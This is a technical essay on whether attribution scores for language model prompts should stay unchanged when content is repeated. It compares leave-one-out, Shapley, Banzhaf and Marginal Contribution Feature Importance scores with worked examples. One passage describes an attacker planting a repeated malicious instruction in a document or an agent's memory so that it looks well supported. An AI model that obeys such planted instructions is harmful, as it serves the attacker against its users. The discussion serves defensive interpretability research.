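# Redundancy invariance as a requirement for explanations of language model outputs

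## Attribution scores and repeated text in prompts

An attribution method gives each part of a language model's input a number, the attribution score, which measures how much that part mattered to a particular output. These scores help people find where an answer came from. For example, Google's AI Overviews once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) traces this advice to a joke Reddit comment in the text supplied to the model, and a good attribution method would give that comment a high score. Redundancy invariance is the requirement that attribution scores not depend on how often the prompt repeats the same content. Prompts repeat content in several ways, and attribution methods do not all measure the same thing, so judging the requirement first means distinguishing these kinds of repetition and measurement.

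### Context units

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From a sequence of tokens it computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. For the input "Is this the Krusty Krab?", to take an example from the blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, the token "No" came out on top with about 36%. Software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response with tokens r₁, …, r_T is therefore a product:

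p(R | C) = p(r₁ | C) · p(r₂ | C, r₁) · … · p(r_T | C, r₁, …, r_{T−1})

Here C is the context, which is everything the model receives before it starts to answer. Every factor in the product depends on all of C. *ContextCite* (2024) uses this product to pose the problem of context attribution, which is to find the parts of C that led the model to generate R.

In most applications the user's question is a small part of the context C. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (Mei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes the context as an assembly of instructions, retrieved knowledge, tool definitions, memory from earlier interactions, the current state of the user or the world, and the request itself. Retrieved knowledge usually means passages that a search program has found in a document collection and pasted into the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

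A context unit is a part of the prompt that the attribution method scores as one item. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), the paper that states the requirement of redundancy invariance, counts as units a block of system instructions, a user query, a worked example, a retrieved passage, a dialogue turn, a tool's output and an entry in an agent's memory. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) starts with large units such as paragraphs and splits only the most important ones into sentences, phrases and words. If an instruction occurs twice within one unit, the two occurrences share one score, so the question of how to divide credit between them arises only when they are in different units.

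### The value function

Most scoring rules are based on a value function, v. Let N be the set of all n units and S any subset of N. Then v(S) measures how strongly the model supports the output when only the units in S are present. For every S, this output is the answer the model gave to the full prompt.

Wang and colleagues take v(S) to be the probability of that answer, while Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, give its logarithm as their example. The choice matters because a rise in probability from 0.01 to 0.1 is a tenth the size of a rise from 0.1 to 1, but the two are equal on the logarithmic scale. Monteiro Paes and colleagues average the log-probability over the tokens of the answer. For services that return only text, they have the model write a new answer from the reduced prompt and take v to be the similarity between the new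 answer and the original. In their example, the question is where Beyoncé was born, and the original answer is that she was born and raised in Houston. When the sentence about Houston is removed, the model replies that the context does not contain the answer, and the similarity is 0.01. When that sentence is shortened to "Born in Houston", the model replies only that she was born in Houston, and the similarity is 0.4.

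The phrase "only the units in S are present" leaves two further choices open. The first is how to make a unit absent. Monteiro Paes and colleagues drop it, while Liaw and colleagues gradually suppress the model's attention to it. One can also replace it, for instance by substituting another place name for "Palm Beach". Replacement avoids broken sentences, but the score then compares the unit with its substitute. The second choice is which parts of the prompt to always keep. Wang and colleagues keep the instruction in every reduced prompt and score only the texts that accompany it. Sengupta and colleagues treat the system instruction and the question as units like any other, so a method in their setting may have to measure how well the model supports an answer when the question is missing from the prompt.

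The value of an empty set of units need not be near zero, since the model may know the answer from its training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a passage which correctly states that the command `df.append()` works in version 1 of the programming library pandas. A model that learned this in training will give the same answer without the passage, so the passage gets a low score even though it supports the answer. A low score can therefore mean either that the unit is irrelevant or that its content is available elsewhere, whether in the model's weights, as in the pandas example, or in another part of the prompt, as with repeated text.

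### How the common scores are obtained

Four rules turn v into scores by adding or removing units.

A unit's standalone score is its effect when it is the only unit present, v({i}) − v(∅). Wang and colleagues omit the subtraction, which does not change the units' ranking.

The leave-one-out score is the drop in v when one unit goes and all others stay, v(N) − v(N∖{i}).

The Shapley value averages a unit's added value over all orders in which one could add the units to an empty prompt. In terms of subsets, it is

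φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i. The scores always add up to v(N) − v(∅), a property that the literature calls efficiency.

The Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf introduced to analyse voting power, averages the same differences but weights every subset equally, at 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) points out that the Shapley weights favour very small and very large subsets over medium-sized ones. Banzhaf scores generally do not add up to v(N) − v(∅), as *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) notes. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) applies the Banzhaf value to parts of language model prompts.

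An example extended from Wang and colleagues shows how much the four can differ. The prompt holds three units: "Alice is taller than Bob", "Bob is taller than Charlie" and "Charlie is taller than Dana". The model outputs that Alice is taller than Dana. Suppose that v is 0.9 when all three units are present and 0.1 when any is missing, so the whole prompt raises v by 0.8.

| Rule | Score of each unit | Sum of the three |
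|---|---|---|
| Standalone | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Shapley | 0.27 | 0.8 |
| Banzhaf | 0.2 | 0.6 |

No unit has any effect alone, which explains the zeros. Removing any one unit loses the full 0.8, so each has a leave-one-out score of 0.8. A unit adds 0.8 only if it arrives last, which happens in two of the six possible orders, so its Shapley value is 0.8/3. Its Banzhaf value is 0.8/4 because it adds 0.8 to only one of the four subsets of the other two units. All of these numbers are correct, but they measure different things about the same model, and repetition will make them differ in other ways.

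These methods also differ in how many model evaluations they need. Leave-one-out needs one for each unit plus one for the full prompt, whereas exact Shapley or Banzhaf values need one for each subset of units, which is over a million with 20 units. In practice, people estimate these values from a random sample of orders or subsets.

Two more families of scores do not require removing text. Attention-based scores use the weights that model components called attention heads place on earlier tokens while processing later ones. The simplest version averages these weights over all heads. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) report in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that such averages are unreliable, and they use removal experiments to learn how much each head should count. The underlying problem, according to *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), is that attention weights do not directly measure a token's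 causal influence on the output.

Gradient-based scores measure how fast the output's log-probability changes when a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, changes slightly. A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies each entry of the embedding by the matching entry of the gradient and adds up the products. It needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model, which is one reason *ABLE* (2026) adopts it. A unit's score can be the sum of its tokens' scores. Because the gradient describes small changes around the full prompt, it may not accurately predict the effect of deleting a whole passage.

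### Four kinds of repetition

Here, a copy is a unit that states the same content as another. A verbatim copy uses the same words, as when a template inserts "Do not reveal personal data" at both the top and the end of the prompt. A restatement uses other words, such as "Keep private information confidential". Deployed systems contain such repeats on purpose. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company's coding assistant, Claude Code, used to have guidance on tools in both its main system prompt and the tool descriptions, because earlier models sometimes needed instructions repeated. Anthropic has since deleted the repeats.

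Partial overlap mostly results from how retrieval works. Programs cut long documents into passages and let neighbouring passages share some text, so that sentences near a cut keep their context. Trinh and colleagues, for instance, use passages of 500 tokens with an overlap of 50. If a search returns two neighbouring passages, a fact in the shared text appears twice, while the rest of each passage appears once. Dropping either passage would therefore lose text that the other doesn't contain.

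The fourth kind is agreement between independent sources. Suppose two inspectors measure a crack in a bridge, neither knowing of the other's visit, and both write that it is four millimetres wide. The second report repeats the content of the first but adds evidence, because two separate measurements are less likely to be wrong in the same way than one is to be wrong. If the second inspector had copied the first one's figure, the prompt might contain the same two sentences, but the second would add no evidence. An attribution method that uses only the model's inputs and outputs cannot distinguish these cases unless the prompt records where the sentences came from.

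Comparing the text of two units shows whether one is a copy of the other, but redundancy also depends on the model. A unit is redundant if it adds no information about the output once the other units are given. A second copy of an instruction is not redundant if the model follows the instruction more reliably after reading it twice, which was the assumption behind Anthropic's old practice. The pandas passage can be redundant even if the prompt contains no copy of it.

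### The requirement and its wording

Sengupta and colleagues introduce the problem with a story about directions. Someone asks three people the way to a café. Person A says to walk straight for two blocks and then turn left. Person B confirms this, but Person C says to go straight and take the second right. The walker turns left. They argue that an explanation should not give all three people equal credit for the left turn, because B added nothing to what A had said and C advised the opposite. It should mainly credit A and give almost nothing to B or C. Otherwise, it falsely suggests that many sources agreed when one piece of information had only been duplicated.

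The verdict on C is hard to dispute. The verdict on B depends on which kind of repetition the story describes. If B only echoes A, there is one source, and the impression of two is an illusion. If B knows the neighbourhood and would have given the same directions unprompted, then two sources did agree, and the walker has good reason to trust the advice more. Even in the echo case, A and B gave the same advice, either would have sufficed, and A differs only in having spoken first.

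In the paper's other example, a language model's prompt repeats a safety instruction five times, word for word. According to the paper, the model's behaviour typically does not change after the first occurrence, but an attribution method that ignores the overlap may assign the instruction roughly five times the importance. The factor of five is illustrative, and whether a method produces a similar one depends on its scoring rule. The practical worry is that an attacker who plants a malicious instruction in a document or an agent's memory, and has it repeated there, could make it look like a well-supported part of the prompt.

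The paper derives its requirement from this and words it in two ways. The first is that "repeating the same content must not increase its attributed importance", and the second asks for "the same importance regardless of how many times the same information is restated". A score that falls with repetition meets the first but violates the second. Both wordings also leave unclear whether "importance" belongs to the content as a whole or to each unit that states it. Suppose a single instruction scores 0.6 and the prompt then repeats it until there are five copies. If each copy now scores 0.12, the total is unchanged but every individual score has dropped. If each scores 0.6, the individual scores are unchanged but the total has grown to 3. If each scores zero, nothing has increased, but the explanation assigns no importance to an instruction that the output may depend on entirely. Neither wording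 covers the units that were not repeated, whose scores can also change when a neighbouring unit is copied.

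## Five conditions that "invariance to repetition" can mean

Sengupta and colleagues use two wordings, "must not increase" and "the same importance", that allow five different conditions on the scores. Some imply others, and some contradict each other.

### When two units count as copies

What should happen to the scores under repetition depends on what happens to the model. Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, supply a definition that makes this explicit. They work with variables in medical data, but it carries over to prompts. A unit a₂ duplicates a₁ if, for every set S that contains neither of them,

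v(S ∪ {a₁, a₂}) = v(S ∪ {a₁}) = v(S ∪ {a₂}).

The model must support the output equally strongly whether the prompt contains one copy, the other, or both. This condition concerns the model's behaviour, so a restatement may meet it even though the wording differs. Two verbatim copies of an instruction fail it if one is in the middle of the prompt, the other is at the end, and the model reacts more strongly to text at the end. The condition also fails if the model follows an instruction more reliably when it appears twice, and in that case a higher score may be correct.

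The proofs below assume that the equation holds for all copies. Under this assumption, adding copies does not change the effect of the whole prompt, D = v(N) − v(∅).

### The conditions in symbols

Let k be the number of copies, counting the original. Let s_j(k) be the score of copy j, G(k) = s₁(k) + … + s_k(k) the group total, and t_u(k) the score of any other unit u. Without repetition, the original's score is c = G(1). Assume for now that c is positive.

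| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| No increase | G(k+1) ≤ G(k) | Adding copies never raises the group total |
| Constant group total | G(k) = c | Adding copies leaves the group total as it was |
| Constant score per copy | s_j(k) = c for every j | Every copy gets the score that the single original had |
| Zero for each copy | s_j(k) = 0 for every j once k ≥ 2 | Once content appears twice, each copy scores zero |
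| Unchanged scores for other units | t_u(k) = t_u(1) for every u | Copying one unit leaves the scores of all others as they were |

"Must not increase" is the no-increase condition. "The same importance" means a constant group total if importance belongs to the content, and a constant score per copy if it belongs to the units. Sengupta and colleagues can hardly mean a constant score per copy, because five copies that each keep the original score give an instruction five times its proper importance, which is exactly what they object to. But other researchers have adopted a constant score per copy as an axiom, and they also call it invariance.

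Take the earlier instruction that scores 0.6 and add a retrieved passage that scores 0.3, so that D is 0.9. The prompt then repeats the instruction until there are five copies. If the passage keeps its score, the three conditions that fix the copies' scores or their total lead to these results:

| Condition | Each copy | Group total | Passage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant group total, in equal shares | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
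| Constant score per copy | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Zero for each copy | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

### Which conditions can hold together

A constant group total implies no increase. Zero for each copy also implies no increase, since the group total drops from c to 0 and stays there. A constant score per copy contradicts no increase, because G(k) = kc grows with every copy. With two copies, the three conditions in the table above require group totals of c, 2c and 0, so a scoring rule can satisfy at most one of them for any unit whose score c is not zero.

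Where scores can be negative, it makes more sense to apply the no-increase condition to the absolute value of the group total. In the café story, person C's advice to take the second right may make the left turn less likely and score −0.2. If the advice appears five times and each copy scores −0.2, the total falls to −1. This satisfies the condition on the signed total, even though the explanation now attributes five times as much negative influence to the advice. Scoring each copy zero would violate it, because the total would rise from −0.2 to 0.

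Everything else depends on whether the scores must add up to D, as Shapley values do. If they must, then in a prompt with only one unit, that unit's score c equals D. When a copy is added, a constant score per copy requires 2c = D, and both equations hold only if c = 0. A fixed sum therefore rules out a constant positive score per copy. It also rules out a score of zero for each copy, since the two copies' scores would then add up to 0 instead of D.

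If the prompt contains other units, their scores can change to keep the total the same, but the results are odd. If each of five copies of the instruction scores 0.6, the copies add up to 3, so the passage would have to score −2.1 to bring the sum back to 0.9. If each copy scores zero, the passage would have to score 0.9, three times its earlier score, though neither the passage nor the model's use of it has changed.

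A constant group total has no such conflict. If the sum is fixed and the other units keep their scores, then

G(k) = D − Σ t_u(k) = D − Σ t_u(1) = c,

so the constant group total follows. The reverse holds only in part. A fixed sum and a constant group total keep the other units' combined score where it was, but credit could still move from one of them to another.

One rule that satisfies all three requirements is to delete every copy but one, compute Shapley values for the shortened prompt, and divide the remaining copy's score equally among all the copies in the original prompt. Each copy then scores c/k, the group total is c, the other units keep their scores, and all the scores sum to D.

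*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) lists the four classical axioms that the ordinary Shapley value satisfies. Efficiency fixes the sum of the scores. Symmetry gives equal scores to two units that add the same amount to every subset. The dummy axiom gives zero to a unit that never adds anything. Linearity requires the scores for a sum of two value functions to equal the sums of the separate scores. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four, so a rule that merges copies must break at least one of them whenever its scores differ from the Shapley value of the full prompt. If the rule recognises copies by their effect on v, it breaks linearity, because two units can be copies with regard to one word of the answer but not the next. If it compares their text, it can break symmetry by overlooking a restatement.

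### Zero for each copy as a rule about redundancy

Giving each copy zero follows from a more general principle, which Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose as a "minimal axiom": an input scores zero exactly when it adds no information about the outcome once all other inputs are known. Each of two copies scores zero under this axiom because the other already supplies its content. The principle makes sense for inputs that only partly overlap with others, but for exact copies the scores leave out information that the outcome may depend on. Reyero Lobo and colleagues avoid this by assuming that no input is an exact function of the others, and they suggest filtering out repeated inputs beforehand. A prompt with five copies of an instruction violates the assumption. RISE, a method from Sengupta and colleagues, applies the principle even to exact copies and gives each of two copies zero.

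Reyero Lobo and colleagues do not think a discount is always right, even for partial overlap. In predicting house prices, for example, the number of rooms and the floor area carry much of the same information. Both should be discounted if the goal is to learn what each adds beyond the other, but not if the goal is to learn which measurements are useful for prediction, because either one is.

*MCIR*, a method for scoring the inputs of predictive models, weakens the condition by comparing each input only with a chosen neighbourhood of related inputs. *MCIR* (2026) proves that an exact duplicate scores zero if its neighbourhood contains the other copy. If a₂'s neighbourhood contains a₁ but a₁'s does not contain a₂, then a₁ keeps its credit and a₂ gets none, so the group total stays constant. But the choice of neighbourhoods, rather than the model, then determines which copy gets the credit.

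### Marginal Contribution Feature Importance

Catav and colleagues start with the example of a scientist who trains predictive models to find out which genes are relevant to a disease. Genes that are active together carry the same information about the disease, so she has equal reason to investigate each of them. A score that shrinks when she measures the same mechanism in more ways would mislead her. Her question is about the disease, whereas a context attribution is about a model, so the value function differs. Here v(S) is the predictive power of a set of features S, for instance how much lower the expected error of the best predictor restricted to S is than that of a predictor with no features. Catav and colleagues assume that v(∅) = 0 and that adding features never lowers v.

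Three axioms define the importance I(f) of a feature f in the full set F. The marginal contribution axiom requires I(f) to be at least v(F) − v(F∖{f}), the leave-one-out score. Under the elimination axiom, removing other features from F can lower I(f) or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. Removal can lower I(f) because some features matter only in combination. For example, if the outcome is 1 exactly when two coin flips differ, neither flip helps predict it unless the other is known. The minimalism axiom requires I to be the function with the lowest scores among those that satisfy the other two axioms.

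Only one function satisfies all three axioms, and Catav and colleagues call it Marginal Contribution Feature Importance, or MCI:

I(f) = max over S ⊆ F of [v(S ∪ {f}) − v(S)].

A feature's score is the most that it adds to any set. Suppose a feature f adds the most to the set S*, and we remove every feature except f and those in S*. In this smaller collection, the marginal contribution axiom requires f to score at least v(S* ∪ {f}) − v(S*). By the elimination axiom, putting the removed features back cannot lower the score. So every function that satisfies these two axioms gives f at least this maximum. The maximum also satisfies both axioms, so the minimalism axiom selects it as the smallest function that does.

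Under the elimination axiom, adding a feature can never lower the importance of another, so a copy cannot lower the original's score. Under the stronger theorem that Catav and colleagues call duplication invariance, adding a copy changes no existing score. Scores cannot fall, because each is a maximum over sets of features, and the copy a₂ only adds more sets. To see that they cannot rise either, suppose that some feature other than a₁ now adds most to a set containing a₂. Replacing a₂ with a₁ leaves v unchanged, by the definition of a copy, so the feature adds just as much to a set that was available before a₂ was added. The original, a₁, adds nothing to a set that contains its copy, so such sets cannot raise its score.

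Since a₁ and a₂ are interchangeable, they also score the same. MCI therefore satisfies two of the five conditions: constant score per copy and unchanged scores for other units.

The paper's main example has three features, f₁, f₂ and f₃, each true or false with equal probability. The outcome is y = f₁ ∧ (f₂ ∨ f₃), which is true when f₁ and at least one of the others are true. The value function is mutual information, the number of bits a set of features reveals about y. The Shapley scores are 0.65, 0.15 and 0.15. When Catav and colleagues add three duplicates of f₁, each of the four copies scores 0.15, while f₂ and f₃ each rise to 0.18. The MCI scores and the totals in this table follow from the definitions.

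| Rule | Copies of f₁ | Each copy | Group total of f₁ | f₂ and f₃, each | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Shapley | 4 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| MCI | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| MCI | 4 | 0.75 | 3.00 | 0.25 | 3.50 |

Most of the drop from 0.65 to 0.15 comes from dividing the score of f₁ among four copies. Catav and colleagues stress that f₂ and f₃ have become the most important features, which is true when features are ranked singly, but the copies of f₁ as a group still score more than three times as much as f₂. Beyond that division, the group total falls by 0.06, which f₂ and f₃ gain, because f₁ provides 0.55 bits by itself but 0.75 bits once f₂ and f₃ are known. With four copies in a random order, one of them is likely to come early, when it provides less, and the later copies provide nothing. In this example the Shapley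 value meets the no-increase condition and fails the other four.

Catav and colleagues also tested duplication on real data. They ranked 50 genes by how well they predict breast cancer subtype in 571 patients, then added three duplicates of the top gene. In the Shapley ranking, this gene fell and the third-place gene moved to first. Under MCI, the duplicates were all as important as the original, and the top of the ranking didn't change. There were small changes further down, which Catav and colleagues attribute to noise. On six other datasets, the Shapley score of the duplicated feature also fell, though the feature lost first place on only two. The theorem makes this result unsurprising. The result confirms that MCI estimates from a random sample of orders behave much like the exact scores, but it cannot show that every copy deserves full credit.

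The standalone score passed the same test perfectly, because it ignores all other features. MCI also accounts for how features work in combination. In the earlier prompt about who is taller than whom, each of the three statements has a standalone score of 0, because the model needs all of them, but an MCI of 0.8.

### What a constant score per copy costs

Those three scores of 0.8 add up to 2.4, while the whole prompt raises v by only 0.8. Catav and colleagues prove that MCI scores always add up to at least v(F), a property they call super-efficiency. If we add the features one at a time, v(F) is the sum of the steps. Each step is one of the differences over which MCI takes the maximum, so no step can exceed the score of the feature added. A reader therefore cannot treat an MCI score as a share of the effect. The group total is kc, so content that occurs five times gets five times the total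 it would get if it occurred once. Adding up scores by source or topic therefore produces the inflation that redundancy invariance was meant to prevent.

Taking a maximum also makes MCI nonlinear. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so when v is the answer's log-probability, a unit's Shapley value for the answer is the sum of its Shapley values for the tokens. A unit's MCI for the answer can be smaller than the sum of its MCIs for the tokens, because different subsets may give the maximum for different tokens. Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022) use the same fact in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* to prove that no score can both satisfy the MCI axioms and make a feature's overall importance the average of its importance in individual cases.

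In a prompt, an additional unit can lower v, contrary to what Catav and colleagues assume. Person C's advice makes the left turn less likely, but MCI cannot give it a negative score. The sets S in the formula may already contain f, in which case f adds zero, so the maximum is never below zero. MCI therefore gives advice against the turn the same score as a remark about the weather.

Duplication invariance also does not cover all redundant text. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (Janssen, Guan and Robeva, 2022) sets a stronger condition, that adding any feature determined by the existing ones should leave all existing scores unchanged. MCI does not satisfy this. Suppose that a prompt states a door code in plain text and also contains a cipher key with nothing to decipher. The model outputs the code, and the key has an MCI of zero. If the same code is then added in encrypted form, the new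 unit is redundant, and the full prompt produces the same answer as before. But MCI also depends on reduced prompts that nobody sent. In one that contains only the encrypted code, adding the key lets a capable model work out the answer, so the key's MCI rises from zero to the full effect of the code.

Janssen and colleagues propose a different score, which measures what a feature adds after removing from the other features everything that depends statistically on it. They prove that this method leaves existing scores unchanged and scores duplicates equally if the data follow a multivariate normal distribution, which text does not. They also fault MCI for underestimating correlated features that matter in combination, for sometimes assigning importance to features unrelated to the outcome, and for the computation it requires, since the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number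 of features. Sampling subsets reduces the computation, but if the values of v are exact, the sampled maximum can be below the true one and never above it, whereas sampling errors in Shapley values go both ways and average out.

### Neighbouring requirements

Three other requirements resemble redundancy invariance closely enough to cause confusion.

Implementation invariance requires that two models which compute the same function get the same explanation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how layer-wise relevance propagation can fail this requirement, using y = x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4. The method starts from the output score of 24 and passes it back through the network, splitting it equally between the two factors of each product. If the network first multiplies x₁ by x₂, the inputs score 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies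 x₂ by x₃, they score 12, 6 and 6. The two networks give the same output for every input, and setting any input to zero lowers the output by 24 in both, so their leave-one-out scores agree. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) shows the same fault in Deep SHAP, which applies the Shapley value layer by layer rather than to the whole network.

Any score that depends only on v is implementation invariant. This includes both the Shapley value and MCI, which treat the copies of f₁ quite differently, so implementation invariance doesn't determine how a score handles repetition. A method can also keep a group's total score constant as copies are added without being implementation invariant. For example, a method could merge the copies in a prompt, run layer-wise relevance propagation on the result, and divide the merged unit's score among the copies. The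 total can still depend on the order in which the network multiplies.

Copies can also make two different functions look alike. Harel and colleagues describe two regression models trained on a pair of identical features. One model puts all its weight on a single feature, and the other divides the weight equally. The models make the same predictions as long as the features are identical, but would make different ones if only one feature changed. Implementation invariance therefore does not require the two models to have equal explanations. Two language models could likewise give the same answer to a prompt with two copies of an instruction while relying on different copies, and only removing one copy would reveal the difference.

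Symmetry compares two units within one prompt, while redundancy invariance compares scores from two prompts. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) distinguishes a weak form of symmetry, which applies only when swapping the two inputs leaves the whole input unchanged, from a strong form, which applies to all inputs as long as the swap never changes the function's output. Verbatim copies fall under the weak form, but restatements need the strong one. The Shapley value gives all four copies of f₁ the same score of 0.15, as symmetry requires, but still changes their group total. The verdict in the café story gives A all the credit and B none, which keeps the group total where it was before B spoke but breaks symmetry if either person's advice would have been enough.

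Stability under rewording and reordering concerns edits that don't change the number of units. Sengupta and colleagues list sensitivity to such edits as a separate failure from giving repeated text too much credit. If a model responds only to meaning, rewording or moving a unit would not change its standalone score, but the group total for five copies would be five times the total for one. A rule that credits only the earliest copy keeps the group total constant, but the credit moves from A to B if B speaks first.

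If a rule merges only verbatim copies, rewording one copy can change the scores even when the model's behavior stays the same. Suppose that "Do not reveal personal data" occurs three times, that any one occurrence is enough, and that the instruction's total effect is 0.6. Merging the copies and dividing the score gives each of them 0.2. If the third copy is changed to "Keep private information confidential" and the model behaves exactly as before, the rule treats the two wordings as separate contents. Either is enough, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.3, which raises the reworded copy to 0.3 and lowers the two verbatim copies to 0.15 each.

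## How common scoring rules react when text is repeated

Sengupta and colleagues warn that "marginal attribution" may give an instruction "roughly five times more importance" when the prompt contains it five times. Whether they are right depends on which of the two established meanings of "marginal" applies.

### Two meanings of "marginal"

In statistics, a marginal relationship between two variables is measured without accounting for any other variables, so a unit's marginal score is its standalone score. In economics and game theory, the marginal contribution of a unit i is what it adds to a set S of units already present, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf scores all use marginal contributions. If a unit has a copy elsewhere in the prompt, the copy doesn't affect the unit's standalone score, but the unit's marginal contribution is zero whenever S contains the copy.

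Sengupta and colleagues don't define marginal attribution. They contrast it with conditioning on the rest of the context, which suggests the statistical meaning of "marginal". But they also direct the criticism at perturbation methods, which remove units and measure the change in the output. They argue that repeated units create several removal points, which increases the marginal effects. However, if any one copy is enough to produce the same output, removing a single copy changes nothing, so each copy's effect is zero and so is their total. Elsewhere they list "splits or duplicates credit" as a single failure, although only duplicated credit raises the group total.

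### Copies of a single content

Suppose a prompt contains k copies of an instruction and nothing else affects the output. Let v be 1 if at least one copy is present and 0 otherwise.

| Rule | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | Any k ≥ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone, each copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standalone, group total | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | k |
| Leave-one-out, each copy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
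| Leave-one-out, group total | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley, each copy | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 1/k |
| Shapley, group total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Banzhaf, each copy | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ |
| Banzhaf, group total | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.31 | k/2ᵏ⁻¹ |

A copy adds something only if no other copy is already present. In a random order of the k copies, each comes first with probability 1/k, which gives the Shapley scores. A copy adds something to only one of the 2ᵏ⁻¹ subsets of the other copies, the empty one, which gives the Banzhaf scores.

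Only the standalone score produces the factor of five, because it keeps each copy's score constant. Leave-one-out gives each copy zero, the Shapley value keeps the group total constant, and the Banzhaf value satisfies only the no-increase condition. So the claim holds for marginal scores in the statistical sense but fails here for the three common rules that use added values. Marginal Contribution Feature Importance is an exception because it uses the largest added value instead of an average, and the sets it considers always include one without other copies.

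The same arithmetic applies when the units are whole language models. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, consider three models that give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Each has a Shapley value of 14/3 and a leave-one-out score of 0. In a test on medical questions, they cloned every model in a team of three and added each clone's score to its original's. The leave-one-out scores had a rank correlation of zero with the reference scores, because leave-one-out by definition gives every cloned model a score of zero and so cannot rank them.

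Jiang and colleagues also present a case meant to show that leave-one-out loses credit even without redundancy. Models A, B and C have Shapley values of 3, 11 and 0, but leave-one-out scores of 0, 8 and 0. If C never contributes anything, B alone must earn all 14 points and A alone must earn 6. B could therefore supply everything that A did, so the two models partly overlap. Leave-one-out gives no credit for the 6 points that both could supply, just as it gave none for all 14 when the answers were identical.

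Two papers criticize how the Shapley value divides credit among copies, but for opposite reasons. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, consider a regression in which the outcome depends on one feature with coefficient β, and d − 1 other features are identical to it. The feature's Shapley value is β²/d, which is close to zero when d is large, and they object that this may lead a reader to think the feature is unimportant. They object to its leave-one-out score of zero for the same reason, though they concede that zero is technically correct, since dropping the feature does not reduce accuracy. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) compares whole models and finds the Shapley value too high. Two identical models each get 1/2, although either could be removed without loss, so a positive score does not show that a model is irreplaceable.

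Both objections are sound, and neither concerns inflation. A single copy's score of 1/k does not show whether the content matters or whether that copy is dispensable. The group total shows the first, and the leave-one-out score shows the second.

### When another unit matters too

The constant Shapley total in the table depends on the copies having the prompt to themselves. Let a be the repeated content and add one other unit, B. In a random order of the k copies and B, there is a chance of 1/(k+1) that B comes before all of the copies. Whichever copy comes first collects everything that the content adds, and the later copies add nothing. The group total is therefore

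G(k) = k/(k+1) · [v({a}) − v(∅)] + 1/(k+1) · [v({a, B}) − v({B})].

The first bracket is what the content adds without B, and the second is what it adds when B is present. Each further copy of the content shifts weight from the second bracket to the first. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) derives the case of one duplicate, where the weights change from one half each to two thirds for the first bracket and one third for the second.

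If the two brackets are equal, the total stays constant. They are equal for the instruction that scored 0.6 next to a passage that scored 0.3, as long as neither's effect depends on the other. But units in a prompt often interact. Suppose someone asks whether a museum is open on a certain Monday in May. Five passages state that it closes on Mondays, and one states that it is shut for repairs all month. Either fact is enough for the answer "No", so the first bracket is 1, the second is 0, and the Shapley total of the copies is k/(k+1). In other cases, the answer needs both facts. Suppose five passages state that Alice is taller than Bob, one states that Bob is taller than Charlie, and the model outputs that Alice is taller than Charlie. Now the first bracket is 0, the second is 1, and the total is 1/(k+1).

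This table shows how the scores change as the number of copies goes from one to five.

| Rule | Either is enough: copies, total | Either is enough: B | Both are necessary: copies, total | Both are necessary: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | 1 → 5 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| Shapley | 0.50 → 0.83 | 0.50 → 0.17 | 0.50 → 0.17 | 0.50 → 0.83 |
| Banzhaf | 0.50 → 0.16 | 0.50 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.16 | 0.50 → 0.97 |

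The same repetition raises the Shapley total from 1/2 to 5/6 in the museum example and lowers it to 1/6 in the height example. A reader would then conclude that Bob's height relative to Charlie mattered five times as much as Alice's relative to Bob, even though the answer depends equally on both. The standalone score, which repetition multiplied by five earlier, stays at zero in the height example because no number of copies supports the answer without B.

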